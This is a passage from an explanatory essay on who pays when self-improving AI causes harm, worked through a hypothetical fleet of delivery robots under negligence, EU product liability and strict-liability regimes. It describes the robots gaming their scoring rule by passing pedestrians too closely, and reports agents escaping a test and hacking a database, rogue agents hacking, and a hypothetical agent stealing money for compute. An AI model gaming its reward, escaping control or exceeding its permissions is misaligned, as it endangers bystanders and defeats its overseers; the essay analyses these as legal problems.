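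An injured person would probably get something weaker than the strict liability that Bessent's phrase suggests. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios (*Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*) that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful. People who sue would then have to show that a company was negligent in its testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. That is harder while the industry is still working out what counts as reasonable safety practice. But Calo thinks negligence law can push companies towards better testing and controls, as it has in computer security.

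Other experts are more doubtful. Eastland reports few precedents on who must pay for harm by rogue agents or how careful developers must be. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security told her it remains unsettled whether AI companies have a legal duty to secure their models against contributing to harm. Another law professor, Gabriel Weil, warned that an agent might do something that would count as a crime if a person did it, and that "no one could be liable under current law" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). In Congress, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed making developers liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. That test is close to negligence, but it would settle whether developers have such a duty.

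Part of the difficulty is specific to hacking. Stanciuc notes that the main American hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to provide when an agent acts on its own. Negligence does not require intent, so the walker's claim would not face this problem. Hayum's doubt about duty also matters less on a pavement, because the law already expects people who operate vehicles and machines near pedestrians to take care.

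The administration has not always favoured developer liability. Tran (2026) reports in *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* that its policy framework of March 2026 advised against state laws that make developers pay when other people break the law with their models. The UK taskforce also thinks such liability should be unusual, but does not rule it out.

The AI critic Gary Marcus supports liability but objects when people use it as an argument against regulation. In *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy* (2026), he argues that liability is pointless without suitable regulation. That is too strong, since courts decided negligence cases long before most safety regulation existed. But a safety standard for retraining would help courts considerably, because they could compare the developer's conduct with a published rule instead of having to work out what reasonable care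 required.

### Weighing the cost of care

The best-known test of reasonable care comes from an American case, *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge broke away from a pier in New York harbour and sank. The employee who looked after it had been ashore for 21 hours, and the court had to decide whether the barge's owner should bear part of the loss. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the size of the resulting loss (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

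B < P × L.

The court thought it fair to expect the owner to keep someone on board during working hours.

Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it. The useful comparison is then between the cost of the precaution and the expected loss it prevents, or

B < (P without the precaution − P with it) × L.

For the delivery robots, the precaution is a review of each weekly update. The second column below uses the original figures. The third is for a case where near-miss reports show that the risk without review is twice as high, and review still lowers it to 0.1%.

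| | Original figures | With near-miss reports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weekly chance of injury without review | 0.5% | 1% |
| Weekly chance of injury with review | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Reduction due to review | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| Expected loss prevented each week | €1,600 | €3,600 |
| Weekly cost of review | €2,000 | €2,000 |
| Is skipping the review negligent? | No | Yes |

The break-even point is an unreviewed risk of 0.6%. Below it the walker gets nothing, and above it the walker has a claim for the full €400,000. Yet the injury record could hardly show which side of the line the robots were on. The chance of getting through 30 weeks without an injury is 86% if the weekly risk is 0.5%, and 74% even if it is 1%. Near misses should be far more common than injuries, so they are much better evidence. But the robots record only contact, and the reports would have to come from walkers or shop staff.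 (Whether it matters that the developer never looked for near misses depends on whose knowledge counts, which is a question about foreseeability.)

If the walker's lawyer argued only about weekly review, the walker might lose a case that should have been won. The lawyer could also argue that the developer should have changed the scoring rule once, so that robots lost points for passing within half a metre of anyone. If that had reduced the risk as much as weekly review, it would have prevented €1,600 of expected loss a week, or €48,000 over 30 weeks. Rewriting the rule would probably have cost much less, although a court would also have to count the cost of slower deliveries.

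### What the formula leaves out

The calculation treats each week separately, but a self-improving system builds on what it learned in earlier weeks. If a reviewer had noticed the close passing in week 10, the robots would not have spent the next 20 weeks building on it. Unless the 0.1% figure already accounts for this, the calculation understates the value of an early review.

It also assumes that the robots should be on the pavement. A company can take every precaution that pays for itself and still cause many injuries by running a very large fleet. English law is somewhat broader here, because the taskforce thinks a court should also ask whether using AI for the task was reasonable at all.

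The formula adds up costs and benefits regardless of who gets them. On the original figures, skipping review saves the developer €2,000 a week and adds €1,600 a week to walkers' expected losses. The total cost to society falls by €400 a week, but walkers get none of the saving and never agreed to the risk. Some people would also object to weighing broken bones against engineers' time at all.

Courts consider industry practice as well as arithmetic when they decide negligence. Cursor tests each new version of its model before release, and if most robot makers did the same, a court might find the developer negligent whatever the sum showed. But a developer can also be negligent when it does what the rest of its industry does. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand's court held tug owners responsible for setting out without working radios, although few tugs carried them, because a whole industry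 can lag behind what care requires. This matters for a young industry with few settled practices, where companies may all be doing too little.

### Careful companies and unpaid victims

The main objection to relying on fault law is that a company can do everything the law requires and an injured person can still go uncompensated. Donald Hawthorne raises this objection in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, questioning whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot remove the risk that AI agents will harm third parties. In the English case of *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a cricket ball flew out of a ground and injured a woman on the road outside. Players had hit balls that far only about six times in 30 years. The House of Lords held that the club had not been negligent, so she lost her claim.

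Defenders of fault law can reply that this is how the law treats most accidents. A careful cyclist who hits someone through bad luck does not have to pay either, and health services and insurance may cover some of the loss. Making companies pay for harm they could not reasonably prevent might also keep useful products off the market. Lyons warns that deterring the use of AI could keep worse human systems in place. The standard of care also rises as people learn from accidents, so after a robot injures a walker by passing too close, developers can no longer claim that such injuries are unforeseeable.

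This last point is weaker for systems that keep learning. The developer might fix the close passing, but the robots could then learn some other behavior that nobody expected. The first person harmed by each new behavior would face the same difficulty as the walker.

Lyons's principle that the same harm deserves the same treatment also counts against relying on fault law alone. Suppose the grocery chain had employed a courier on a cargo bike who brushed past people to save time and hit one of them. A court would probably find the courier careless, and the chain would owe €400,000 through vicarious liability, however well it had trained and supervised him. If a robot does the same thing, the walker has to show carelessness in the companies' own decisions, so the chain may have removed the walker's best claim by replacing the courier with a robot.

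On the original figures, skipping the weekly review was not negligent, and a walker who sues only over that would recover nothing. If near-miss reports had indicated a risk of 1% a week, skipping it would have been negligent and the developer would owe €400,000. The developer has only €100,000, so the walker could collect the rest only if another party, such as the grocery chain, was also liable.

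## The view that the developer answers as maker of a defective product

The walker's negligence claim depended on whether a weekly review was worth €2,000. Product liability removes that question because a court examines how safe the product was instead of how carefully its maker behaved.

Supporters of this view reject the defence that nobody chose the robots' behaviour, since nobody chooses for a phone charger to explode either. A Green member of the European Parliament made that comparison in October 2026, when lawmakers were arguing over whether to bring back separate AI liability rules: "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative" (Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Unlike the walker, the developer designed the robots and their training, earns money from them and can build the cost of injuries into the price.

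### Software as a product

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) applies this reasoning to AI. It replaces a 1985 directive under which lawyers disagreed about whether software was a product. The new directive covers products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026, while older ones stay under the 1985 rules. Suppose the grocery chain bought its robots in January 2027.

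In the September text of the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), Article 4 includes software in the definition of a product. Recital 13 mentions AI systems by name and makes no distinction between software that runs on a device and software that runs in the cloud. (Recitals are numbered paragraphs before the articles in which the legislators explain their aims. They help courts interpret the articles but cannot override them.) Januschewsky (2026) writes in *Neue Produkthaftung* that a company that sells software will be liable for the software's faults, just as an appliance maker is for a short circuit.

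Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody develops or supplies it as part of a business, but a company that builds such software into its own product is still liable for the software's defects. Information is not a product, so the rules do not cover the contents of an e-book. A robot that hits someone is clearly a product, but it is harder to say whether dangerous advice that a chatbot has learned to give counts as a product defect or as information.

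A manufacturer is anyone who develops or makes a product, has someone else design or make it, or presents themselves as the maker by putting their name on it. The robots' developer qualifies. The laboratory that supplied the base model made a component, and it is also liable if the model was defective and made the robots defective. The grocery chain is normally just a user, but if the robots carried only the chain's name, the walker could argue that the chain had presented itself as their maker. Where several companies are liable, their liability is joint and several.

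### When a learning robot is defective

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court must consider all the circumstances, including nine that the article lists, such as the product's design, its reasonably foreseeable use and any recall. Unlike the 1985 directive, the article also lists "the effect on the product of any ability to continue to learn" after it reaches the market.

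The reason, according to Recital 32, is that people can legitimately expect a product's software and algorithms to be designed to prevent dangerous behaviour. A manufacturer that designs a product "with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" should therefore remain liable if that behaviour causes harm.

This turns Matthias's argument around, because building a machine whose behaviour nobody can predict becomes a reason to hold its maker liable.

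Warnings might have excused Sparrow's programmers, but they don't help the developer much, even setting aside that the walker never saw the manual. Under recital 31, a manufacturer cannot avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect, because the test is the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect.

Other people's misbehaviour doesn't reduce the developer's liability to the walker either. If teenagers had blocked the robots for fun, and the robots had become defective by learning to push past people, the developer would still owe the full amount. Only the walker's own fault could reduce it.

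An injury alone does not prove a defect. If someone trips and falls against a robot that has stopped to let them by, the robot is probably not defective. The injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, although the directive eases that burden in some cases. The defect looks fairly clear in the case of the robot that passes people with only a hand's width of room, since people on a pavement are entitled to expect more.

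### The defence that nobody could have found the defect

Article 11(1)(e) gives the developer its best defence, which lawyers call the development risk defence. A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given "the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge". Under Recital 52, the standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible, whatever the manufacturer knew, so a small developer could not use the defence merely because it had never heard of reward hacking.

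The defence is hard to reconcile with recital 32, which says that a maker should remain liable for unexpected behaviour. It seems odd to then excuse the maker because the behaviour was impossible to discover. A developer would argue that the defence should prevail because it is in a binding article, while recital 32 is only a recital.

Whether the defence applies depends largely on what a court treats as the defect. The developer would say it was the habit of passing too close, which nobody could have found at launch because the robots had not learned it yet. The walker would say it was a design that let robots learn from their trips without losing points for near misses. Anyone who read the scoring rule could have found this flaw at launch. Recital 32 supports the walker's description, because it bases liability on the decision to design a product that can develop unexpected behaviour. On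 this reading, the two provisions are reasonably consistent, and the defence covers only dangers that no expert knew how to look for.

The timing also favours the walker. Recital 52 mentions only the period when the product was within the manufacturer's control, which suggests that the defect must have stayed undiscoverable throughout that period. Article 11 is less clear, because it refers to the state of knowledge when the product reached the market "or" while it was within the manufacturer's control, which might let a developer rely on the earlier date alone. A developer that retrains its robots every week probably still controls them, though that question needs separate treatment. The defence depends on whether anyone could have discovered what the robots were already doing, even if no one could have predicted it. By week 30, someone with a tape measure could have discovered the close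 passing in an afternoon.

In 1995, under the older rules, Germany's Federal Court of Justice refused the defence to a mineral-water company after a bottle with a hairline crack exploded and injured a child. The industry knew that such cracks occurred, so it did not matter that inspectors could not find every one. A court could treat a known tendency of AI training the same way, even if developers cannot find every bad lesson a system learns.

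The defence could still succeed for the least understood systems, such as a model that passes every known test and fails only in a rare combination of circumstances that no existing method could have found. The less anyone understands about how such a model works, the easier it is for the developer to prove that the defect was undiscoverable. This result is awkward because the law was revised partly to deal with AI.

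Article 18 lets member states keep existing rules that remove the defence for undiscoverable defects, and introduce new ones for specific types of product if the public interest justifies it. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), Finland will continue to exclude the defence, Hungary limits it for medicines, and Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products. A developer could therefore be liable for the same undiscoverable defect in Finland but not in Germany.

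### Losses that fall outside

The directive compensates only natural persons, not companies, and only for certain kinds of damage. Suppose the robot that injured the walker also broke a laptop and a courier's bicycle, and the police then closed the pavement outside a café.

| Loss | Covered? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The walker's treatment and lost wages | Yes | They result from a personal injury |
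| The walker's pain and suffering | Depends on the country | National law decides whether to compensate it |
| The walker's laptop, used at home and at work | Yes | Only property used exclusively for work is outside |
| Files on the laptop that the walker also uses for work | No | Data used for work are outside, even if the use is mixed |
| The courier's bicycle, used only for deliveries | No | It is used exclusively for work |
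| The damaged robot | No | The defective product itself is outside |
| The café's missed sales | No | This is a purely financial loss |

Compensation for the losses that count has no upper limit, and Januschewsky notes that a €500 deduction for property damage no longer applies.

These limits matter less for robots than for systems that work on a screen. If a self-improving programming tool deletes a company's database, it destroys only professional data and injures no one. If a recruitment system learns to reject applicants because of their race, that discrimination does not by itself create liability under recital 24. The people and companies affected would have to rely on contracts, negligence or other statutes.

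### National laws

An injured person normally cannot sue a private company under a directive itself. Member states first have to write it into national law, in this case by 9 December 2026. Less than four months before that deadline, Reed Smith counted three states that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), 12 with draft legislation and seven that had taken only initial steps. It knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

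Germany's parliament passed the new act on 8 October, and the official gazette published it on 27 October, as Januschewsky reports. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), the government bill behind the act, describes it as the first comprehensive reform of German product liability law since 1989. Austria's justice ministry had circulated a draft, but by 4 December the government had not put a bill before parliament.

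If a country misses the deadline, its courts have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can. They might not be able to do so if the old statute plainly excluded software. The directive will also apply in part of the United Kingdom. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains that Northern Ireland has to implement it under the Belfast Agreement, though it had made no significant progress by June. A walker in Belfast could therefore eventually have a stronger claim than one in Liverpool.

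### American courts and the meaning of "product"

American product liability claims usually allege a manufacturing defect, a defective design or a failure to warn users, as Tech Policy Press' *From Dolls to Downloads Courts Reimagine Product Liability for the Digital Age* explains. A claim about close passing would allege a defective design, because every robot in the fleet behaved as its training had shaped it to.

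Before considering the design, however, an American court must decide whether the system is a product. Courts have traditionally been reluctant to treat software as one, as Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* also describes. That reluctance would not affect a walker who sues over a physical robot, but it could be a serious obstacle to a claim against the laboratory that supplied the base model, or to any claim about a system that exists only as software.

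The leading ruling on AI is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, from a federal court in Florida in May 2025. Megan Garcia sued Google and the maker of Character A.I., an app in which people talk to chatbots that play characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She alleged that he had become addicted to the app. According to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product?*, the court held that the app was a product for the purposes of her claims as long as the defect lay in its design and not in the ideas or expressions within it.

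The companies had asked the court to dismiss the case before trial. At that stage a court decides only whether the claim could succeed if the alleged facts are true, so the court made no finding on whether the app was defective or caused the death.

The case also raised the question of whether Google could be liable as the maker of a component, its language model. *What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability* interprets the rulings as a sign that existing law is flexible enough to deal with AI harm without new doctrines. That would be encouraging for a walker who wants to sue a base-model laboratory, but an early ruling by a single trial court is weak evidence for it.

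Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) traces the reasoning in *Garcia* to lawsuits over social media addiction. The companies in those suits argued that they provided services, not products. The claimants targeted design choices, such as endless scrolling and push notifications, rather than the posts users saw. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues, 2026) reports that in *Nazario v. ByteDance*, a New York trial court likewise let product liability and negligence claims about the design of an algorithm go forward.

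In March 2026, a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing features that harmed young users. Because negligence is a finding of fault, the verdict did not establish that those features are products. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* argues that California courts should treat them as products.

The distinction between design and expression works well for delivery robots, since passing too close expresses nothing and the scoring rule is a design choice. It is harder to apply to a companion chatbot that learns from its users' reactions how to keep them talking, because the reward is a design choice but the harm comes through words. Someone suing the developer would do better to challenge the reward than anything the chatbot wrote.

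Many American courts decide whether a design is defective by asking whether the maker could reasonably have used a safer one. This test reintroduces much of the cost calculation from negligence law and applies it to the design. The walker would still have a strong case, because a scoring rule that penalised close passes is an obvious and probably cheap alternative.

### Ruling out the excuse of autonomy

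The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, wrote the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* as a model bill for state legislatures. It would settle the threshold question by defining every frontier AI model as a product, however much the model learns or adapts. A frontier model is, roughly, one that can do several kinds of intellectual work and could cause death, serious injury or major disruption if it ran without meaningful human control.

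Section 4 would also stop a developer from arguing that its model acted autonomously, unexpectedly or contrary to its design. Harmful outputs would count as the model's product whether or not anyone had foreseen them.

California has already enacted a similar bar. Under AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend itself by saying that the system caused the harm autonomously. The statute is not limited to product claims, so it would apply to the grocery chain as well as the developer. But defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. The robots' developer could therefore still argue that no reasonable company would have expected the robots to cause the harm.

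Both texts remove an excuse, but the walker would still have to prove the case. Under the model bill, that means showing that the model was defective. Courts would apply each state's existing tests for defects and also consider whether people could realistically monitor and stop the model, whether the companies had reasonable safety procedures, and whether the developer had tested the model properly before release. Proper testing includes retesting after fine-tuning or a material increase in the model's abilities. A developer that retrained robots every week without any review would do badly on all three.

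These factors mostly concern what the developer did, so the bill is partly a return to negligence. A company that tested thoroughly would have a better defence than a careless one, even if their products behaved identically. The European test is stricter in principle because it depends on how safe the product is. But the bill gives courts something more definite to examine than public expectations.

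The bill also defines who is liable more broadly than the directive does. Developers, distributors and deployers would be jointly and severally liable if their own acts or omissions were a direct enough cause of the harm (passive investors would not count as developers). The bill would void contracts that make a business customer cover a frontier developer's liability under it. The Institute argues that developers routinely use such contracts to push liability onto companies that can do little to test the underlying model.

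The bill may not cover the delivery robots. It excludes models built and used for a single well-defined task in a constrained environment. Delivering groceries is arguably a single task, but a city pavement is hardly a constrained environment. The bill is more likely to cover the laboratory's general-purpose base model.

### What safety to expect from a system that is still learning

Critics of this approach can object that nobody knows how safe a learning system ought to be. People know what to expect of a kettle because they have used kettles for a century, but they have little experience of robots that change every week and, as Matthias pointed out, have to make some errors to learn. A court that compared such a robot with a perfect one would have to treat every injury as proof of a defect, while comparing it with others on the market would let the industry set its own standard.

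Recitals 30 to 32 provide the start of a reply. The test is what the public is entitled to expect, which may differ from what people actually expect or what the industry has achieved. People can also judge a result without understanding the learning behind it. A walker is entitled to the same room on the pavement whether the robot learned to steer last week or a programmer wrote every line of its code. The robot passes close because it is still learning, but the walker doesn't have to accept that.

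This is convincing where people already have a standard for the behaviour, as they do for passing someone in the street. It is less convincing for tasks where even good performance leaves many errors. Suppose a hospital's diagnostic tool retrains every month. Doctors miss 6% of tumours, and the latest update cut the tool's miss rate from 5% to 4%. The average patient is now safer, but the tool misses one rare type of tumour that the previous version caught, and a patient with that type dies.

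Neither the articles nor the recitals give a figure that would settle the case. Under Article 7(3), the patient's family could not win merely by showing that a better version already existed. They would have to persuade a court that the public is entitled to expect updates not to remove abilities that patients depend on. That expectation is plausible, but a developer could reply that enforcing it would block updates that save lives overall. Courts will probably have to decide this one kind of product at a time, and early claimants will bear much of the uncertainty.

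### The walker's claim

The walker should win against the robots' developer under the European directive, provided the accident happens in a country that has made the directive part of its national law. The directive covers the injury, the close passing is very likely a defect, and the developer would struggle to prove that nobody could have discovered it. On the original figures, negligence law gave the walker nothing for the missing reviews, whereas under the directive the developer owes the full €400,000.

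The developer has only €100,000 and no insurance. The laboratory would probably not be liable, because the defect came from the developer's scoring rule, not the base model. The grocery chain would owe the remaining €300,000 only if it counted as a manufacturer, for instance because the robots carried its name as though it had made them. Member states may set up schemes to compensate people whose defendants are insolvent, but the directive does not require them to. Unless another defendant is liable or such a scheme exists, the walker would win the case but collect only a quarter of the loss.

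The claim also requires a defect in the robot. Even with weekly reviews, the chance of an injury was 0.1% a week. If a robot with a sound scoring rule and careful reviews had still hit the walker, a court might find no defect, and the developer would owe nothing.

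## The view that the developer answers however careful it was

Some lawyers and campaigners think the developer should pay even if it took every care and the robot had no defect. Their model is the law on abnormally dangerous activities, under which whoever carries on the activity pays for the harm it causes.

This view appeals partly because it seems fair. The developer profits from the robots and helps decide how many there are, while the walker gets nothing from them and can hardly avoid the pavement. If neither could reasonably have prevented the injury, someone still has to bear the loss, and the developer seems the better choice.

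### Blasting, tigers and dogs

A contractor who blasts rock near a town has to pay if debris goes through someone's roof, even if he used the smallest charge that would work and followed every safety rule. Someone who keeps a tiger has to pay if it escapes and mauls a neighbour, however strong the cage was. Both exposed other people to an unusual danger that they could not remove by being careful.

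To decide what else belongs in this category, American judges often turn to the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of case law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and practising lawyers. It lists six factors:

- how high the risk of harm is
- how serious the harm is likely to be
- whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk
- how common the activity is
- whether it suits the place where it happens
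- whether its danger outweighs its value to the community

The later *Restatement (Third)* has only two conditions. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common use.

Whether care could have prevented the harm often decides the case. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a tank car leaked a toxic, flammable chemical in a railway yard near Chicago. A federal appeals court refused to hold the shipper strictly liable because careful maintenance or inspection could have prevented the leak, so it thought negligence law was adequate. A strict liability claim over the delivery robots would probably fail for the same reason. On the original figures, weekly review removes four fifths of the risk, and the remaining risk seems closer to that of ordinary traffic than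 to that of dynamite.

Advanced general-purpose models are a better candidate. In 2024 van der Merwe and colleagues thought that developing and releasing them could conceivably qualify, because only a few firms do it and the risks might become unusually large, for instance if AI systems learned to carry out cyberattacks on their own. That condition is no longer hypothetical, since OpenAI's agents have escaped from a test and hacked into Hugging Face's database. It is harder to say how far care can reduce the risk. If known methods could have prevented the escape, a court might treat it like the leaking tank car.

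Another obstacle, Van der Merwe and colleagues point out, is that courts typically decline to hold a manufacturer strictly liable for a dangerous object after it has sold or otherwise given up control of it. A dynamite maker, for example, does not answer for its customers' blasting. A developer that sold its robots outright could rely on this limit, but one that retrained them every week would find it harder to argue that it had given up control.

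A robot that learns is arguably more like a dog than a tiger. Under the traditional common-law rule, a dog's owner is strictly liable only if he knew, or had reason to know, that this particular dog had a dangerous habit. (Many places now have statutes that make owners pay for the first bite too.) Under the same rule, the robots' developer would not be strictly liable for a habit it had no reason to know about, but it would be once it received near-miss reports showing that the robots were crowding people. This is a sensible middle position for machines that are mostly harmless, but it doesn't help the first person hurt by each new habit.

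### What changes when the developer always pays

Strict liability is supposed to make developers more careful. On the original figures, it doesn't do so in the most obvious way.

| Expected weekly amounts | No review | Weekly review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of review | €0 | €2,000 |
| Walkers' losses | €2,000 | €400 |
| Developer's total under strict liability | €2,000 | €2,400 |

A developer that has to pay for every injury still saves €400 a week by skipping the review. It makes the same comparison as a court applying Learned Hand's formula, and pays for a precaution only if the precaution costs less than the injuries it prevents. If near-miss reports showed that the risk was 1% a week without review, and review still lowered it to 0.1%, skipping review would cost the developer €4,000 a week in expected damages. Reviewing would cost €2,400 (€2,000 for the review and €400 in expected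 damages), so the developer would review. A developer that wanted to avoid being found negligent would make the same choice.

Strict liability does shift the remaining losses from walkers to the developer. On the original figures, a developer that skips review owes nothing in negligence for doing so, and walkers bear €2,000 a week in expected losses.

Steven Shavell, in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), explained why strict liability affects safety as well as fairness. In a negligence case, a court considers how carefully someone did an activity but seldom how much of it they did. Suppose the robots bring in €1,500 a week after running costs but before any damages, and cost walkers €2,000 a week. Under negligence, a careful developer keeps the €1,500 and leaves the robots on the pavement. Under strict liability, it loses €500 a week and has a reason to withdraw them, run fewer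 of them or keep them off the busiest streets.

Strict liability also gives the developer a reason to look for safeguards that no court has thought of. If penalising close passes in the scoring rule cost €10,000 once and worked as well as weekly review, the saving of €1,600 a week would repay it in the seventh week, so the developer would profit from finding this alternative itself. In negligence, the walker's lawyer would have to find it and persuade a court that a reasonable company would have adopted it. This matters a good deal for self-improving systems, because the engineers who write the reward are much better placed than a judge to see what might go wrong with it.

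All of this assumes that the developer can pay what it owes. The robots' developer can't, so it has less incentive to prevent harm, and the walker is less likely to be compensated.

### Damages for the accident that didn't happen

Gabriel Weil, the law professor who warned that no one might be liable for a rogue agent's acts, makes one of the most developed cases for strict liability. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argues that training and deploying advanced AI should count as an abnormally dangerous activity. It endangers people who have no contract with the company and no influence over it. Negligence law handles that risk poorly because a court would focus on particular precautions, such as whether the company ran a certain test. If nobody yet knows how to make such a system reliably safe, the most important decision is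 whether to build or release it at all, which courts rarely examine in negligence cases.

A commentary from LawAI, a legal research institute, applies similar reasoning to a California safety bill. It argues that laboratories should face consequences whether or not the state's attorney general can prove that a safety plan was inadequate. Otherwise a laboratory may work out which formal requirements it has to meet instead of what would make the system safe.

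Weil recognises that ordinary damages do little about the worst outcomes. A company cannot pay more than it has, and after a large enough disaster there might be no functioning court to sue in. A developer would therefore treat a loss of €1 trillion much like any other loss that would bankrupt it. Weil proposes charging the developer for the larger risk when a smaller accident reveals it. The court would compensate the injured person as usual and add punitive damages that reflected the catastrophe the same failure might have caused. Punitive damages are payments beyond the loss itself, and courts normally reserve them for malicious or reckless conduct, a requirement Weil would drop here.

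A simplified version of the calculation goes like this. Let *q* be the probability that a system causes an uncompensable loss of size *H*, and *p* the probability that it causes a smaller accident which ends in a successful claim. The developer faces the full expected cost of the larger risk if the extra damages *D* satisfy

p × D = q × H, so D = q × H ÷ p.

Suppose the chance of a €1 trillion catastrophe is one in a million, and the chance of a smaller accident that reveals the risk is 1%. The expected loss from the catastrophe is €1 million, so the extra damages should be €100 million, even if the accident itself did only €50,000 of harm.

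The smaller accident has to reveal something about the larger risk. If an agent escapes from a test and steals €50,000 to buy computing power, the theft shows a failure of control that could have been far worse with a more capable model. A developer that wanted to avoid the extra damages would have to work on that failure. By contrast, the delivery robots endanger only a few pedestrians at a time, however badly they learn to drive, so damages for the injury would be €400,000, with little or nothing extra.

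The weak point is *q*, because experts' estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe differ by far more than a factor of ten. Moving from one in a million to one in 100,000 would raise the extra damages from €100 million to €1 billion. Weil's supporters can answer that leaving the risk out treats it as zero, which is almost certainly wrong. That is a good reason to include some figure, but juries could still disagree about which one. American constitutional law is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be acceptable, and the ratio in the example above is 2,000. A statute that set the amounts in advance might have a better chance of being upheld than a jury's award, though it would face a challenge too.

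### The model bill on catastrophic harm

Judges are slow to extend the list of abnormally dangerous activities, so some advocates want legislatures to do it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (July 2026) is a model bill for American states, separate from the group's product liability bill. It has no legal force until a legislature enacts it.

Section 5 declares the development, training and release of a frontier model to be abnormally dangerous, and makes its developer liable for catastrophic harm "without regard to fault, negligence, recklessness, or intent". The harm has to reach at least one of four thresholds:

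- 100 deaths
- substantial injury or illness to 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion of property damage

Deaths and injuries count if they come from a single event or add up over 12 months across all of one developer's models. Many small accidents could therefore qualify together. This rule suits a system that spreads the same learned mistake to thousands of machines.

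The Institute gives its reasons in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026). It compares frontier AI with blasting and the handling of toxic chemicals, and argues that victims cannot prove negligence or a defect when the evidence about design and training is inside a few laboratories. Under the bill, victims would not have to prove either. They would still have to show that the model caused the harm, and some of that evidence is in the same laboratories.

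The bill would make only frontier developers liable. These are companies that have carried out or directed a training run above a set amount of computation, provisionally 10²⁶ operations, and that develop, maintain or control a frontier model. Every such developer that contributed to the model would be jointly and severally liable unless its contribution was too remote. The bill would exempt deployers, users, universities and independent businesses that build on someone else's model, though they could still face claims under other laws.

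A threshold based on one training run fits bootstrapping poorly. A company that improves a model through hundreds of modest updates might never make a single run large enough to meet the threshold, and better methods let developers reach the same ability with less computation. Several of the draft's exemptions also refer to a "high-capability AI model", a term the draft never defines.

Laboratories that publish a model's weights would answer only for "reasonably foreseeable" catastrophes, and only for five years after release. Their liability would again depend on foreseeability, which self-improvement makes especially uncertain in this case. A laboratory can foresee that others will retrain its model but not what the resulting system will learn.

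Because of its thresholds, the bill would not cover an accident that killed 99 people and did $900 million of damage, unless the accident also injured enough people or disrupted infrastructure. The victims could still sue in negligence or under product law, which the bill preserves, but the Institute considers those claims unrealistic. The bill also applies mainly where Weil thinks ordinary damages fail. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that liability cannot give a company a financial reason to avoid harm beyond what the company is worth, and that judges sometimes limit liability because it would be enormous. If the bill also covered smaller accidents that reveal a danger, it would warn developers without bankrupting them.

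### The SAFE AI Act and other proposals in Congress

A federal proposal may reach less extreme cases. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Don Beyer and Celeste Maloy, two Democrats and a Republican, released an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act on 19 November 2026. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Jacobs's office, the outline includes mandatory safety frameworks, incident reporting, civil penalties and a federal minimum that states could exceed. Civil penalties go to the government, however, and do not compensate injured people.

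According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the discussion draft that followed does make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The walker's case fits both conditions well, since the walker had no contract with anyone and nobody intended the robots to pass so close. But the rule does not necessarily impose strict liability. A developer could not excuse itself by saying that nobody chose the behaviour, though depending on the final wording, it might still escape liability by proving that it took reasonable care. The Act is also aimed at frontier AI, so it is more likely to apply to the laboratory behind the base model than to the small company that trained the robots.

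As of 4 December the Act was still a draft with one Republican backer. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, and Hashim and colleagues consider this delay its biggest problem. A system that retrains weekly would go through about 78 versions in that time.

Senators Hawley and Murphy's bill would make both the developers and the operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents, according to Graham (2026) in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. Several senators argued that liability would give companies more incentive to prevent attacks by rogue agents, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.

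### Evidence from other industries

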